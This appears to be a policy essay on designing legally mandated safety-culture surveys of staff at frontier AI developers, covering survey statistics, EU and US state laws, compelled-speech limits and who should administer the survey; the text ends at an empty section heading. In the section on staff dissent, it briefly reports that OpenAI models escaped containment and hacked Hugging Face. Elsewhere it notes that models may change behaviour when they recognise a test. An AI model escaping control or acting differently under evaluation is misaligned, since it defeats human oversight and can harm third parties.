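# Designing a mandated staff survey for frontier AI developers

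## What a mandated staff survey is and what exists today

A mandated staff survey is a questionnaire that the law requires a company to let its workers answer, though workers may decline to take part. A survey about AI safety would target frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. A statute would usually identify them by their revenue or the computing power they use in training. As of late 2026, no legislature appears to have enacted such a requirement.

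The administrator, the body that runs the survey, invites the covered staff (the workers entitled to answer), collects their answers and calculates the results. Some items are core questions, worded identically for every company so that a regulator can compare developers' results. The administrator reports percentages for the whole company and for each team that reaches the minimum reporting size, the smallest number of respondents for which it may show a result. A law can add a trigger, a rule stating which result leads the regulator to act, for instance by sending inspectors.

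### What staff can report that documents and tests cannot

Much of what outsiders know about safety inside a frontier developer comes from the company's own documents. The main one is the frontier safety framework, a published policy on how the company will identify and limit catastrophic risks from its models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of these policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. They also warn that a company's internal controls may be stronger or weaker than its public commitments. Reading the framework more closely won't show which is true, but employees often know.

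Tests of the models fill a different gap. Testers learn what a model can do and how it behaves, but not whether a manager cut the testing short to meet a launch date, or whether the engineer who found a fault thought it wise to mention it. Testing has a weakness of its own, too. xAI, in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), conceded that a system which recognises a testing environment may change its behaviour, intentionally or not. (xAI develops the Grok models.)

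Whistleblower law serves part of the same purpose. It protects people who report a particular wrong, but it depends on them deciding that the report is worth the risk. A survey reaches all staff and takes each of them a few minutes, but it doesn't provide details. A regulator might learn that a third of a department doubts it could stop a launch, but not which launch people had in mind. A survey also can't establish that a model is dangerous, and staff who feel entirely free to speak may still overlook the same problem.

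Researchers distinguish safety culture, the shared habits and priorities that decide how an organisation treats safety in practice, from safety climate, which is what staff say about those habits at one moment. A questionnaire measures climate. Suppose a company routinely lets launch dates override unfinished tests. That routine is part of its culture and may last for years. The share of staff who agree, in a given month, that management puts safety ahead of launch dates is part of its climate, and it can rise after a frank all-staff meeting or fall after a publicised accident while the routine stays the same. New recruits may not have lived through a launch yet, and a team that has never disagreed with management may sincerely report that disagreement is safe. A high score is therefore weak evidence of a good culture when nothing has tested that culture. A low score is stronger evidence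 of a poor culture, since staff gain little by reporting a fear they do not feel, although workers campaigning for a pause in development might mark their employer down on purpose.

### How to calculate and read a result

Take an invented company with 3,000 covered staff, of whom 1,800 answer. The response rate is the share of covered staff who answer:

1,800 ÷ 3,000 = 60%

One question asks whether staff agree that they can raise a safety concern without harming their careers. Of the 1,800 respondents, 450 strongly agree, 720 agree, 270 neither agree nor disagree, 240 disagree and 120 strongly disagree. The favourable score is the percentage of respondents who choose either of the two most positive of the five answers:

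(450 + 720) ÷ 1,800 = 65%

That figure describes the people who answered. The other 1,200 may think differently, and the error that results when they do is non-response bias. If *r* is the response rate, *F* the favourable score among respondents and *N* the score that the silent staff would have given, the score for the whole company is

*T* = *rF* + (1 − *r*)*N*

If the staff who did not respond are warier than their colleagues and *N* is 45%, then *T* is 0.6 × 65% + 0.4 × 45%, or 57%, eight points below the published figure. *T* would be 39% if every non-respondent held an unfavourable view and 79% if all of them held a favourable one. The answers alone cannot narrow that range. Even the direction of the error is uncertain, because some people stay silent for fear that their employer will identify them, while others are contented but busy.

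A company-wide score can also mislead when everybody answers honestly. Suppose the 1,800 respondents include a team of 60 who test models for dangerous abilities, and only 20 of them answer favourably. The team's score is 33%, but leaving it out would raise the company's score only from 65% to 66%. The company's score can rise because critics leave. If 100 of the 360 people who disagreed left, and everyone else gave the same answers the following year, the score would rise to 1,170 out of 1,700, or 69%.

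### From a forum suggestion to the European Code

One early proposal for publishing such results came from an online discussion of AI Lab Watch, a project that scored AI companies on their safety practices. Someone asked what a company could publish to show that its safety culture and governance were adequate, preferably something outsiders could judge objectively. A participant who said they had no settled view replied with a list of ideas, the first of which was that companies run anonymous surveys of employees' attitudes to safety and publish the results. The list also included financial rewards for whistleblowers and regular reports on how much computing power each safety team had received. The proposal did not include wording for the questions or an outside body to run the survey.

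The closest official text to a mandated staff survey is the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025), which offers companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act's duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Under Measure 8.3 of its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, companies promote "a healthy risk culture", a term close to safety culture. The measure lists seven examples of indicators. The fourth is that anonymous surveys show that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks (roughly, large-scale harms from the most advanced models), know the channels for doing so, and understand the company's safety framework. Other examples include leaders who explain the framework to staff, reporting channels that staff use and managers act on, and an absence of retaliation.

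Measure 8.3 covers three sensible questions, which are whether it is safe to speak up, whether staff know where to go, and whether they understand the rules. But it is a weak basis for a survey requirement. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission calls the Code voluntary, and a company may prove compliance with the Act by other means. The listed signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains Measure 8.3. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not listed.

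A signatory need not run a survey either. Samwald and colleagues join their seven examples with "and/or", so a company can point to the other six. Measure 8.1, on who holds responsibility for risk, sets out a detailed list and presumes that a company which follows all of it has fulfilled the measure. Measure 8.3 has no such presumption, so a company gets no guaranteed credit for running a survey. The wording also gives companies a reason not to ask their staff, because the indicator is a favourable finding and bad results would be evidence against the company.

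The drafters also did not specify who runs the survey, how the questions are worded, how often staff answer them or who sees the results. Elsewhere in the chapter, signatories commit to keeping track of their risk management processes and decisions, and to showing them on request to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these rules. The AI Office could perhaps obtain survey results this way, if a company had any and if the office read the clause broadly enough.

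### Company surveys and company questionnaires

Among published company policies, xAI's came closest to promising a staff survey. Stelling and colleagues gave it 50% on their risk-culture criterion for possibly surveying employees, while eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower. But the December 2025 version proposed a forecasting poll, which would not show whether employees are afraid to report faults. The poll would ask them for their "views and projections of important future developments in AI", such as capability gains and benchmark results, and xAI listed it among things it "may publish". The European drafters allow for such polls elsewhere in their chapter, where companies may draw on surveys to estimate how soon a model will pass a given level of risk.

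xAI has since dropped the idea. The employee survey is missing from xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, and surveys now figure there only among the methods for studying matters such as the effects of models on people. NVIDIA, the chip maker, earned the highest risk-culture mark from Stelling and colleagues, 75%, partly because it interviews its engineering teams to pick up early signs of risk. That is closer in purpose to a safety survey, but the company puts the questions to its own staff and keeps the answers.

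The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, sends companies a questionnaire that people sometimes mistake for a staff survey. Each company decides who fills it in, and the answers describe official policy. The 2025 questions on whistleblowing covered whom the company's policy protects, who investigates, whether staff can report anonymously, and how quickly someone must reply. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, skipped that part. OpenAI answered that its policy allowed anonymous reports with technical protection for the reporter. xAI answered that its policy did not provide for anonymous reporting and that investigators needed management's approval to begin.

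That last answer seems to conflict with xAI's own December 2025 framework, which states that employees can report breaches of the framework anonymously, with protection from retaliation. The company may have changed its policy during the year, or the two texts may refer to different channels. Outsiders cannot tell from the company questionnaire. Asking staff whether they know of an anonymous channel, and whether they would trust it, would do much to resolve this.

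Companies can also ignore the questionnaire. Five of nine completed it for the summer 2026 edition, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*; Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received an F overall and Alibaba a D-. Companies with poor practices may avoid the questions, or reviewers may have given low marks partly because they had less information. The grades alone don't show which explanation is right. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, is encouraged by the turnout, since companies at first showed little or no interest and now more than half take part. The four that did not respond matter more to a legislator, because the same kind of company would presumably opt out of a voluntary staff survey.

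### Staff dissent in 2026

Interest in what AI workers think rose sharply after July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nine people told The New York Times, whose article The Irish Times republished, that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, and that many agreed the industry was building AI too fast. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned and accused his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Colleagues wrote in a group chat that he had only made public what they had all been saying. Some workers then urged top executives to pause development. Others joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. A new group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, set out to help workers hold companies to their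 safety commitments.

The most serious report came on 24 November from the news site Axios. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. It reported that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Some sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training of new models to stop. Employees said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security work, and that it might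 hold back "even when it costs us".

None of this shows how many people hold these views. Two dozen sources would be less than 1% of the staff of the invented company above, and Mills's sources were spread across two companies. "Many employees" could mean a twentieth of the workforce or most of it, and a group chat consists of people who chose to join it. Executives who believe that the critics are a vocal minority have no published figures to support them either. A survey would still be useful now that safety researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind voice their fears under their own names, because those who speak publicly are a self-selected few. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for AI regulation, told the same reporters that people had long kept quiet for fear of seeming alarmist.

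After Mills's report, Representative Greg Casar of Texas said that the public deserved to hear directly from the employees who were raising the alarm, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. A congressional hearing would produce detailed testimony from a few named witnesses, while a survey would produce thousands of anonymous answers without that detail.

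No known bill or official proposal from 2026 names a staff survey. In June two members of Congress released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Its requirements for frontier models include transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) followed in July, and an online commentary, *Congress moves at tech pace*, describes a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, a public register of frontier developers and yearly checks on the independence of auditors. A separate bill would protect individuals who come forward. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) analyse it in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, written for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which has also run its own survey. California's law on frontier models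 already requires large developers to keep anonymous reporting channels, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' briefing *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Such a channel produces information only when someone uses it, so a lack of reports can mean that staff have no concerns or that they do not trust the channel.

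## Choosing the legal basis and whom the survey covers

### What the survey is for

Legislators should settle the purpose of a survey first, because the purpose decides which powers the statute must contain. If they want to compare companies, every developer's staff must answer the same questions, the law must define who counts as staff, and someone must have the power to publish the results. If they want to target inspections, the regulator needs confidential results for each team, because a company average can conceal problems in one team. It also needs the power to inspect. California's frontier AI law gives no agency that power over developers, so adding a survey to that law alone would not serve this purpose. A survey meant to help companies improve needs much less legislation, perhaps only a duty to run one each year and show the board what staff said. Each company could then ask about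 its own tools and launch process, though nobody could compare results across companies.

The purposes also conflict. Managers who expect a public ranking have a reason to coax good answers out of their teams, and such answers are useless to an inspector or a board. A statute can still serve two purposes if it separates the data for each, for instance by publishing company-wide scores and sending team results only to the regulator. The drafters should say which purpose comes first, partly for legal reasons. American courts weigh a law that compels speech against the interest the government claims to serve, and a vague interest is hard to defend. EU data protection law lets an organisation collect personal data only for purposes it has specified in advance.

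### Three state laws and a Californian bill

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as so alike that they form a de facto national standard. All three laws determine coverage first by the computing power used in training, and they put the heaviest duties on companies with high revenue.

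| Law | Companies covered | Main public bodies | Dates | Could a regulator add a survey by rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Attorney General; Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 2026 | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Office within the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 | Possibly |
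| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Probably not |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ training operations or more | European Commission, through its AI Office | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Perhaps, as a way of meeting an existing duty |
| FRONTIER Act (a federal bill) | More than 10²⁶ training operations, with two higher tiers | A new Under Secretary of Commerce | Not enacted | Probably |

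The California Legislature would have to amend its *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) to require a staff survey, because the law lets only one agency make rules, and only for one purpose. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports of safety incidents, may name federal rules that count as equivalent to the state's own incident reporting. The Attorney General can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation but cannot create duties. From January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature each year whether to update the definitions of frontier models and developers. A city such as San Francisco could not require the survey instead, because SB 53 overrides local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

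A company can bind itself without any amendment. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers their internal governance. If a company wrote a yearly staff survey into its framework and then skipped the survey, the Attorney General could seek a penalty. But the company could delete the promise if it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. xAI's withdrawal of its proposed employee poll shows how easily a company can remove such wording.

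An amending bill would also have to address the confidentiality of survey results. The California Legislature exempted incident reports, companies' assessments of internal risks and risk staff's reports from the state's public records law. The exemption does not cover survey results, so a journalist could request any that a state agency held, and the agency would need another ground to refuse. Lawmakers could add survey results to the exemption, but the state constitution would require them to justify the change with formal findings.

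New York's regulator looks better placed to require a survey. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), describes the RAISE Act as quite similar to the Californian law, except that it requires more detailed frameworks and gives companies 72 hours rather than 15 days to report incidents. Later amendments placed oversight in a new office of the Department of Financial Services, and that office appears to have a general power to make regulations. It is uncertain whether that power covers a staff questionnaire. The office could argue that staff know whether their employer follows its framework, so their answers are evidence of compliance. A company could reply that if legislators had wanted regulators to question the whole workforce, they would have said so in the act. The legislature could settle the question with a one-sentence amendment authorising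 the survey.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026 and that Illinois, unlike California and New York, requires yearly independent audits. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed version, appears to contain no general power to make rules. The agency does decide the form of a disclosure statement that large developers must file each year, but the act lists contents such as owners, addresses and contacts, and a survey would fit poorly with these.

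The Illinois audit is more promising. The auditor must assess a company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority, and may see all the material reasonably necessary for the job. The act neither prohibits nor requires a staff survey as part of this work. However, the company chooses and pays the auditor, so a firm that questions 3,000 employees may lose the next contract to one that reads documents. Illinois also charges each large developer a share of the cost of running the act, and could use the same charge to pay for a survey.

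SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in California in 2025, would, as introduced, have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection in injury lawsuits. A private body could require a staff survey for certification, without the state writing any questions. But developers willing to face lawsuits without that protection would not apply, and they might be the companies whose staff have the most to report.

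### The EU AI Act

The AI Act applies to more companies than the American laws do. As Kodama and Chen note, it binds every company that has used at least 10²⁵ operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver. The American threshold is ten times as high.

The Act does not mention staff surveys. Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks. One way to show compliance is to follow the Code of Practice, which gives a staff survey as an optional example. If the AI Office finds the Code inadequate, Article 56 lets the Commission adopt common rules for carrying out the existing duties. The Commission could perhaps use that power to make the survey compulsory. It would have to show that a staff survey is a method of assessing systemic risk and not a new duty, and a company could challenge that in the EU's courts.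 An amendment by the European Parliament and the Council would be legally safer but much slower.

Article 91 gives the Commission a narrower power, to request information it needs to check compliance. The Commission could use it to obtain the results of a survey that a company already runs, but not to order a company to run one. Companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, may receive more of these requests, because the AI Office knows less about how they comply.

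### Federal pre-emption in December 2026

A federal law can pre-empt, or displace, state law on the same subject, but at the start of December 2026 no federal statute had pre-empted the three state frontier laws. The main attempts so far have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The December 2025 order created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal regulation impliedly overrides conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to do that.

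Federal pressure can change or stop state AI legislation without a court ruling. Colorado rewrote its AI Act before any judge had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, a bill with the same 10²⁶ threshold passed a House committee unanimously, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). A state that proposes a staff survey should expect a similar letter.

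Congress could preempt state surveys. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. A survey that an outside body runs and a state publishes looks very much like a transparency or verification requirement. The bill exempts generally applicable laws, but a duty that falls only on frontier developers is not generally applicable. A state might defend the survey as workplace law, but it could not be confident of winning.

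Trahan, a Democrat and one of the bill's two lead sponsors, changed course on 19 November with a new outline that would let stricter state laws stand and displace only weaker ones. The full text had not been published by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If the federal law contained no survey, there would be a good argument that a state survey was stricter, although the outline does not specify who would decide.

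The July bill has little time left, because it will lapse if it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it went to two House committees on 23 July. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in the next Congress, and that Trahan may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. President Trump can veto a bill that passes, and those majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override him.

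A federal statute would also be the strongest legal basis for a survey. The July text that the U.S. House of Representatives received directs the new Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for companies' frameworks and for outside assessments of the largest developers. The frameworks must address internal governance and the assessments cover governance practices, so the Under Secretary could plausibly write a staff survey into either set of rules. A legislator who wants a survey would do better to add an explicit clause than to rely on that reading.

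In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for federal law, Khan warns that Congress could override state laws before the federal replacement is working. This would be a particular problem for a survey, because the state's yearly series would stop at once, while a federal agency would need months to appoint an administrator, test questions and collect the first answers. Congress could avoid the gap by letting state surveys continue until the first federal results come out. The freeze on state laws in the earlier Great American AI Act draft would have lasted three years, or three rounds of a yearly survey. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, the Utah bill's author, called that "a lifetime in AI" at a debate on 1 December.

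### Compelled speech and who publishes

The First Amendment limits laws that make companies speak. The case closest to a staff survey is *X Corp. v. Bonta*, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided in September 2024. A California law required large social media companies to report to the Attorney General on whether and how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court held that these reports compelled companies to give opinions on contested subjects, in categories the state had chosen. It applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, and found that the requirement would probably fail. California later settled the case and agreed not to enforce the disputed parts.

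Courts are more lenient when a law requires a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its services. The number of employees who answered a survey probably qualifies. A statement that 35% of staff would not call it safe to raise concerns is a fact about the answers, but a company would argue that it carries a controversial message about the company. If the law required the company to publish that statement on its own website, the company would cite *X Corp.* in its challenge.

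Publication by the regulator may not be enough by itself to avoid the problem, even though the government is free to speak for itself. The Californian law also required social media companies to send their reports to a public official for publication, and that did not save the law. The court objected to making the companies compose the reports. A staff survey fares better on this point if an outside administrator runs it, because the company composes nothing. Employees answer the questions, the administrator calculates the score, and the regulator announces it. The company only has to supply a list of staff and let them answer.

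The company becomes the author again if it runs the survey and files the results, or if the law orders it to explain a poor score or publish a plan for improving its culture. A law can safely invite the company to comment beside its score, but requiring a comment brings back the *X Corp.* problem.

The staff list also needs protection. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's demand that charities disclose their major donors to the state, which had promised to keep the names confidential. Employees differ from donors, and governments routinely collect payroll records, but a list of people the state wants to question about their employer's conduct would still be safer with the administrator than with the Attorney General.

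None of this is settled. *X Corp.* concerned a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks a law while the case continues, and it does not bind the federal courts in Illinois or New York. SB 53 requires companies to describe publicly how they manage catastrophic risk, which comes closer to compelled opinion than a survey run by outsiders would.

### Paperwork approval, data protection and works councils

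The Paperwork Reduction Act requires federal agencies, but not state ones, to get approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget before putting the same survey questions to ten or more people, even if answering is voluntary. The agency normally invites public comment for 60 days, then sends the questionnaire to the budget office and allows another 30 days for comment. Approval lasts for three years at most, and a material change to the questions requires new approval.

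Hiring a contractor does not avoid review under the Paperwork Reduction Act, because the act also covers surveys that an agency sponsors. Collecting only a company-level return from five or six developers does not avoid it either, because the implementing rules presume that a request addressed to most of an industry reaches at least ten people. The delay is tolerable for core questions that rarely change, but it would be a serious obstacle if a regulator wanted to add a question two weeks after an accident. The approval requirement also lets a White House that dislikes the survey hold it up without repealing anything. Congress can exempt the survey from the act, and should decide whether to do so when it writes the mandate.

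In Europe the main constraint is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It covers the names and email addresses used for the invitations and any answers the administrator could link back to a respondent, but not answers that nobody can trace to a person. Some answers may also reveal political opinions or trade union membership, which the GDPR protects more strictly. Anyone who handles personal data needs a legal ground. Consent is a weak ground at work, where people may feel unable to refuse their employer. A legal duty is stronger, but it must come from EU or member state law. If California ordered a developer to survey its Paris office, the order would not by itself make the processing lawful in France, but a clause in the AI Act requiring the survey would.

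Works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees in many European workplaces, add a further step. In Germany the works council must consent to staff questionnaires, and it has a say over technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour. How far these rights apply to a voluntary, anonymous survey depends on its design. If an EU law fixed the questions and method, councils would have less to negotiate. That would save time, but it would also remove people who could vouch for the survey to wary colleagues. Consulting the councils while drafting the questions would keep some of the staff's trust.

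### Which companies count

The number of operations used in training is a convenient first test, because companies know it and can often predict it before training starts. The revenue test is less suitable for a survey. Under SB 53, a laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold little would not be subject to the duties on large developers. The July FRONTIER Act counts spending, but its large tier requires both at least $1 billion in spending on AI development and more than $50 million in revenue over three years. A laboratory with $4 billion in spending and no product would fall outside it. A survey law could use the computing threshold alone, but it might then cover companies with 40 employees, and the minimum reporting size could keep most of their results from being reported.

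Thresholds can also change; the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise them but not lower them. If a company dropped out of coverage, its yearly survey results would be interrupted, perhaps just after a bad one, so a survey law could keep each company covered for two or three years after it last met the threshold.

Corporate structure causes more trouble than thresholds. SB 53 adds up the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, but it defines the developer as the "person" that trained the model. Google and Meta train frontier models within groups that also sell advertising and run social networks. One subsidiary may own the computers while another employs the safety staff. A survey of a single legal entity could miss relevant staff, and a group could ensure this by moving their contracts to another subsidiary. A survey of all of Google would reach well over 100,000 people, most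 of whom never work on its Gemini models. A company that only does AI has neither problem, so its score would not be comparable with Google's under either rule. The law should define covered staff by what they work on, whichever company in the group employs them.

### Which workers count

SB 53 and the Illinois act already define a "covered employee" as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Companies already have to identify these people to tell them their legal rights, which makes the definition convenient. But it is a poor definition for a survey, because it leaves out engineers who train the models and see the deadlines, and it lets the company influence who counts through its job descriptions. Suppose that, in the example company, only the team of 60 testers who answered the survey fell within the definition. The company's score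 would be 33%, against 65% for all 1,800 respondents. Both figures are useful, but if a law used one definition for one company and the other for its rival, their scores would not be comparable.

Adding staff who work far from the models also changes the score. Suppose the example company's 3,000 covered staff all train, test, secure, release or manage AI models, and the law adds 1,000 sales staff, of whom 600 answer. If 85% of those 600 answer favourably, the company's score rises five points, though nobody has changed their mind. If most of them choose the neutral answer because they have no opinion, and only 40% answer favourably, the score falls six points.

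| Who counts | Respondents | Favourable answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff who work on models | 1,800 | 1,170 | 65% |
| The same, plus contented sales staff | 2,400 | 1,680 | 70% |
| The same, plus sales staff who mostly have no opinion | 2,400 | 1,410 | 59% |

A rival with no sales staff and a score of 68% would rank above the example company if only staff who work on models counted, but below it if the example company's contented sales staff counted too. The simplest remedy is to compare companies only on staff who work on models and to report everyone else separately. There is some reason to let sales staff answer, because they may have useful information, such as having promised a customer a launch date before the tests had finished.

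The survey could easily miss contractors, because the payroll does not list them. They may include people who test models for dangerous answers or guard the computers, and they may worry more than employees about losing their work. The Illinois audit already covers how a developer's controls work for contractors as well as employees. A survey law could cover contractors who have spent, say, three months in the past year on a company's models, and require the company to get their addresses from the agencies that employ them. If the example company had 500 such contractors and 200 answered, its overall response rate would fall from 60% to 57%, which is too small a drop to justify leaving them out.

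A survey of current staff can also make a company look better when its critics leave. When 100 critics leave the example company, its score rises from 65% to 69%. Suppose 60 of them answer a leavers' questionnaire, all unfavourably. Adding their answers to the rest lowers the score only to 66%, and readers can't tell from the average why it changed. Reporting separately that none of 60 recent leavers answered favourably would be far more informative. The law would have to make companies pass on leavers' personal contact details, with a limit of perhaps a year after departure, since the company may have changed after that.

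Staff in foreign offices are the hardest group to cover by law. A California statute can impose duties on a company in San Francisco, but it cannot easily protect that company's employees in London or Zurich. Kodama and Chen note that SB 53's whistleblower protections cover staff based in California, while the EU's cover staff whose contracts are governed by EU law. Excluding foreign offices would miss whole research teams and let companies move difficult teams out of the survey's reach. A workable compromise is to invite foreign staff wherever local law allows, tell them which protections apply to them, and publish the score both with and without their responses.

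### One survey for several jurisdictions

Four regulators could soon want to survey the same few thousand people. If each sent its own questionnaire, staff would tire of them and the wording would diverge. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, told the December panel that the real question about pre-emption is whether there is "a harmonized national approach or not". The industry's call for harmonization is fair in the case of a staff survey, and regulators can meet it without giving up state law.

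SB 53 and the Illinois act each let a developer meet the state's incident-reporting rules by following an approved federal equivalent. A survey clause could likewise accept a survey run under the law of another state, the federal government or the EU, if it used the same core questions, the same definition of covered staff and an independent administrator. It could also borrow from the FRONTIER Act, which lets state attorneys general choose to receive the reports that companies send to the federal regulator.

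A shared survey would help small offices and small states most. If a developer employed 12 people in Illinois, an Illinois-only survey could not publish any results without exposing those employees, while a shared survey would give the state the company's overall result. However, if four regulators held the team results, a public records request to the one with the weakest exemption could make them public. The administrator should therefore keep the individual answers and send each regulator only the percentages it can legally keep confidential. The GDPR's rules on sending personal data abroad would also apply to answers from European staff, which is a reason to keep those answers on a server in the EU and export only the totals.

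## Choosing who runs the survey

The administrator can change a survey's result without falsifying anything, for instance by choosing whom to remind to answer. Suppose the example company's 3,000 covered staff work in two divisions of 1,500, and 80% of people in the first would answer favourably but only 50% in the second. If 900 people reply in each, the company scores 65%. If the administrator sends reminders only to the first division, perhaps 1,050 people reply there and 600 in the second, and the score rises to 69% even though nobody has changed their mind.

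A law that fixed the questions but let the company handle everything else would leave plenty of room for this. Legislators have five main arrangements to choose from.

| Who runs the survey | Independence from the company | Staff list | Respondents' trust | Cost | Knowledge of AI work | Risk of political interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company, to a set standard | Low | Complete | Lowest where staff are most afraid | Lowest | Highest | Low |
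| A contractor the company picks from an approved list | Moderate | Complete | Moderate | Moderate | Varies by firm | Low |
| One contractor the regulator hires for all companies | High | Complete, if the law compels companies to supply it | Probably high | Moderate, with one set-up for all | Needs outside advisers | Moderate |
| The regulator or a statistical agency | High | Complete, if the law compels companies to supply it | Divided | Probably highest | Depends on recruitment | High |
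| A non-profit, without the company's help | High | None | High among those it reaches | Lowest for the state | Often good | Low |

### How the five arrangements compare

A company that surveys its own staff already has the list, the software and people who know what each team does. The regulator could set the wording, the dates and the number of reminders. But employees who fear their managers would have to confide in a system that the managers' colleagues run. Staff who trust the company would answer candidly and staff who don't would answer politely, so the worst employers would gain most from the arrangement. The arrangement would also expose the law to a challenge under *X Corp.*

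If an approved contractor runs the survey, the company does not handle the answers. Hospitals in England hire approved contractors for the NHS staff survey. The regulator checks firms' methods before approving them and can remove a firm that breaks the rules. However, the company still chooses the firm and decides whether to hire it again. Firms may also handle reminders or half-finished questionnaires differently, which would make it harder to compare companies.

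If the regulator hires one contractor to survey every company, all staff get the same invitation on the same day and no company can dismiss the contractor. The law would then have to require companies to hand over their staff lists. The contractor would hold the names, addresses and teams of almost everyone who builds frontier models, and recruiters and foreign intelligence services would want that list. A general survey firm may also know little about AI development. For example, it might not realise that a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, so staff who take "launch" in a question to mean public release would leave out the period that worries them most. Paid advisers who have worked at developers could catch such mistakes, provided they no longer hold shares in those companies.

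A regulator could run the survey itself, as Australia's bank regulator did when it surveyed staff at the firms it supervises. That removes the contractor's commercial interest, but an office with a small budget would have to recruit survey specialists, and some employees will be more reluctant to confide in a government than in a survey firm. Statistical agencies have the specialists and a long record of keeping answers secret. In the United States, however, the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act generally lets an agency use answers collected under its confidentiality pledge only for statistics about groups that don't identify the people or organisations in them. An agency that published Anthropic's score, or sent it to an inspector, would break that rule. Congress could write an exception, but that would somewhat weaken the pledge that makes people trust the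 agency.

Governments also interfere with surveys they dislike. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report. The same month the Office of Personnel Management cancelled that year's survey of federal employees, saying it wanted to revise the questions. A regulator that hires a contractor to run the survey could still be pressured to delay the contract or decline to renew it. Legislators can reduce the risk by writing the survey date into the statute and letting the contract run for several years.

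A non-profit can start without any law, and no minister can cancel its survey. But it has no staff list and no power to compel anyone. When four developers ignored the Future of Life Institute's company questionnaire, it could still grade them because its reviewers work largely from public documents, as Axios reported. An outsider who wants to know what staff think can't fall back on public documents in the same way.

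### California's survey of electricity workers

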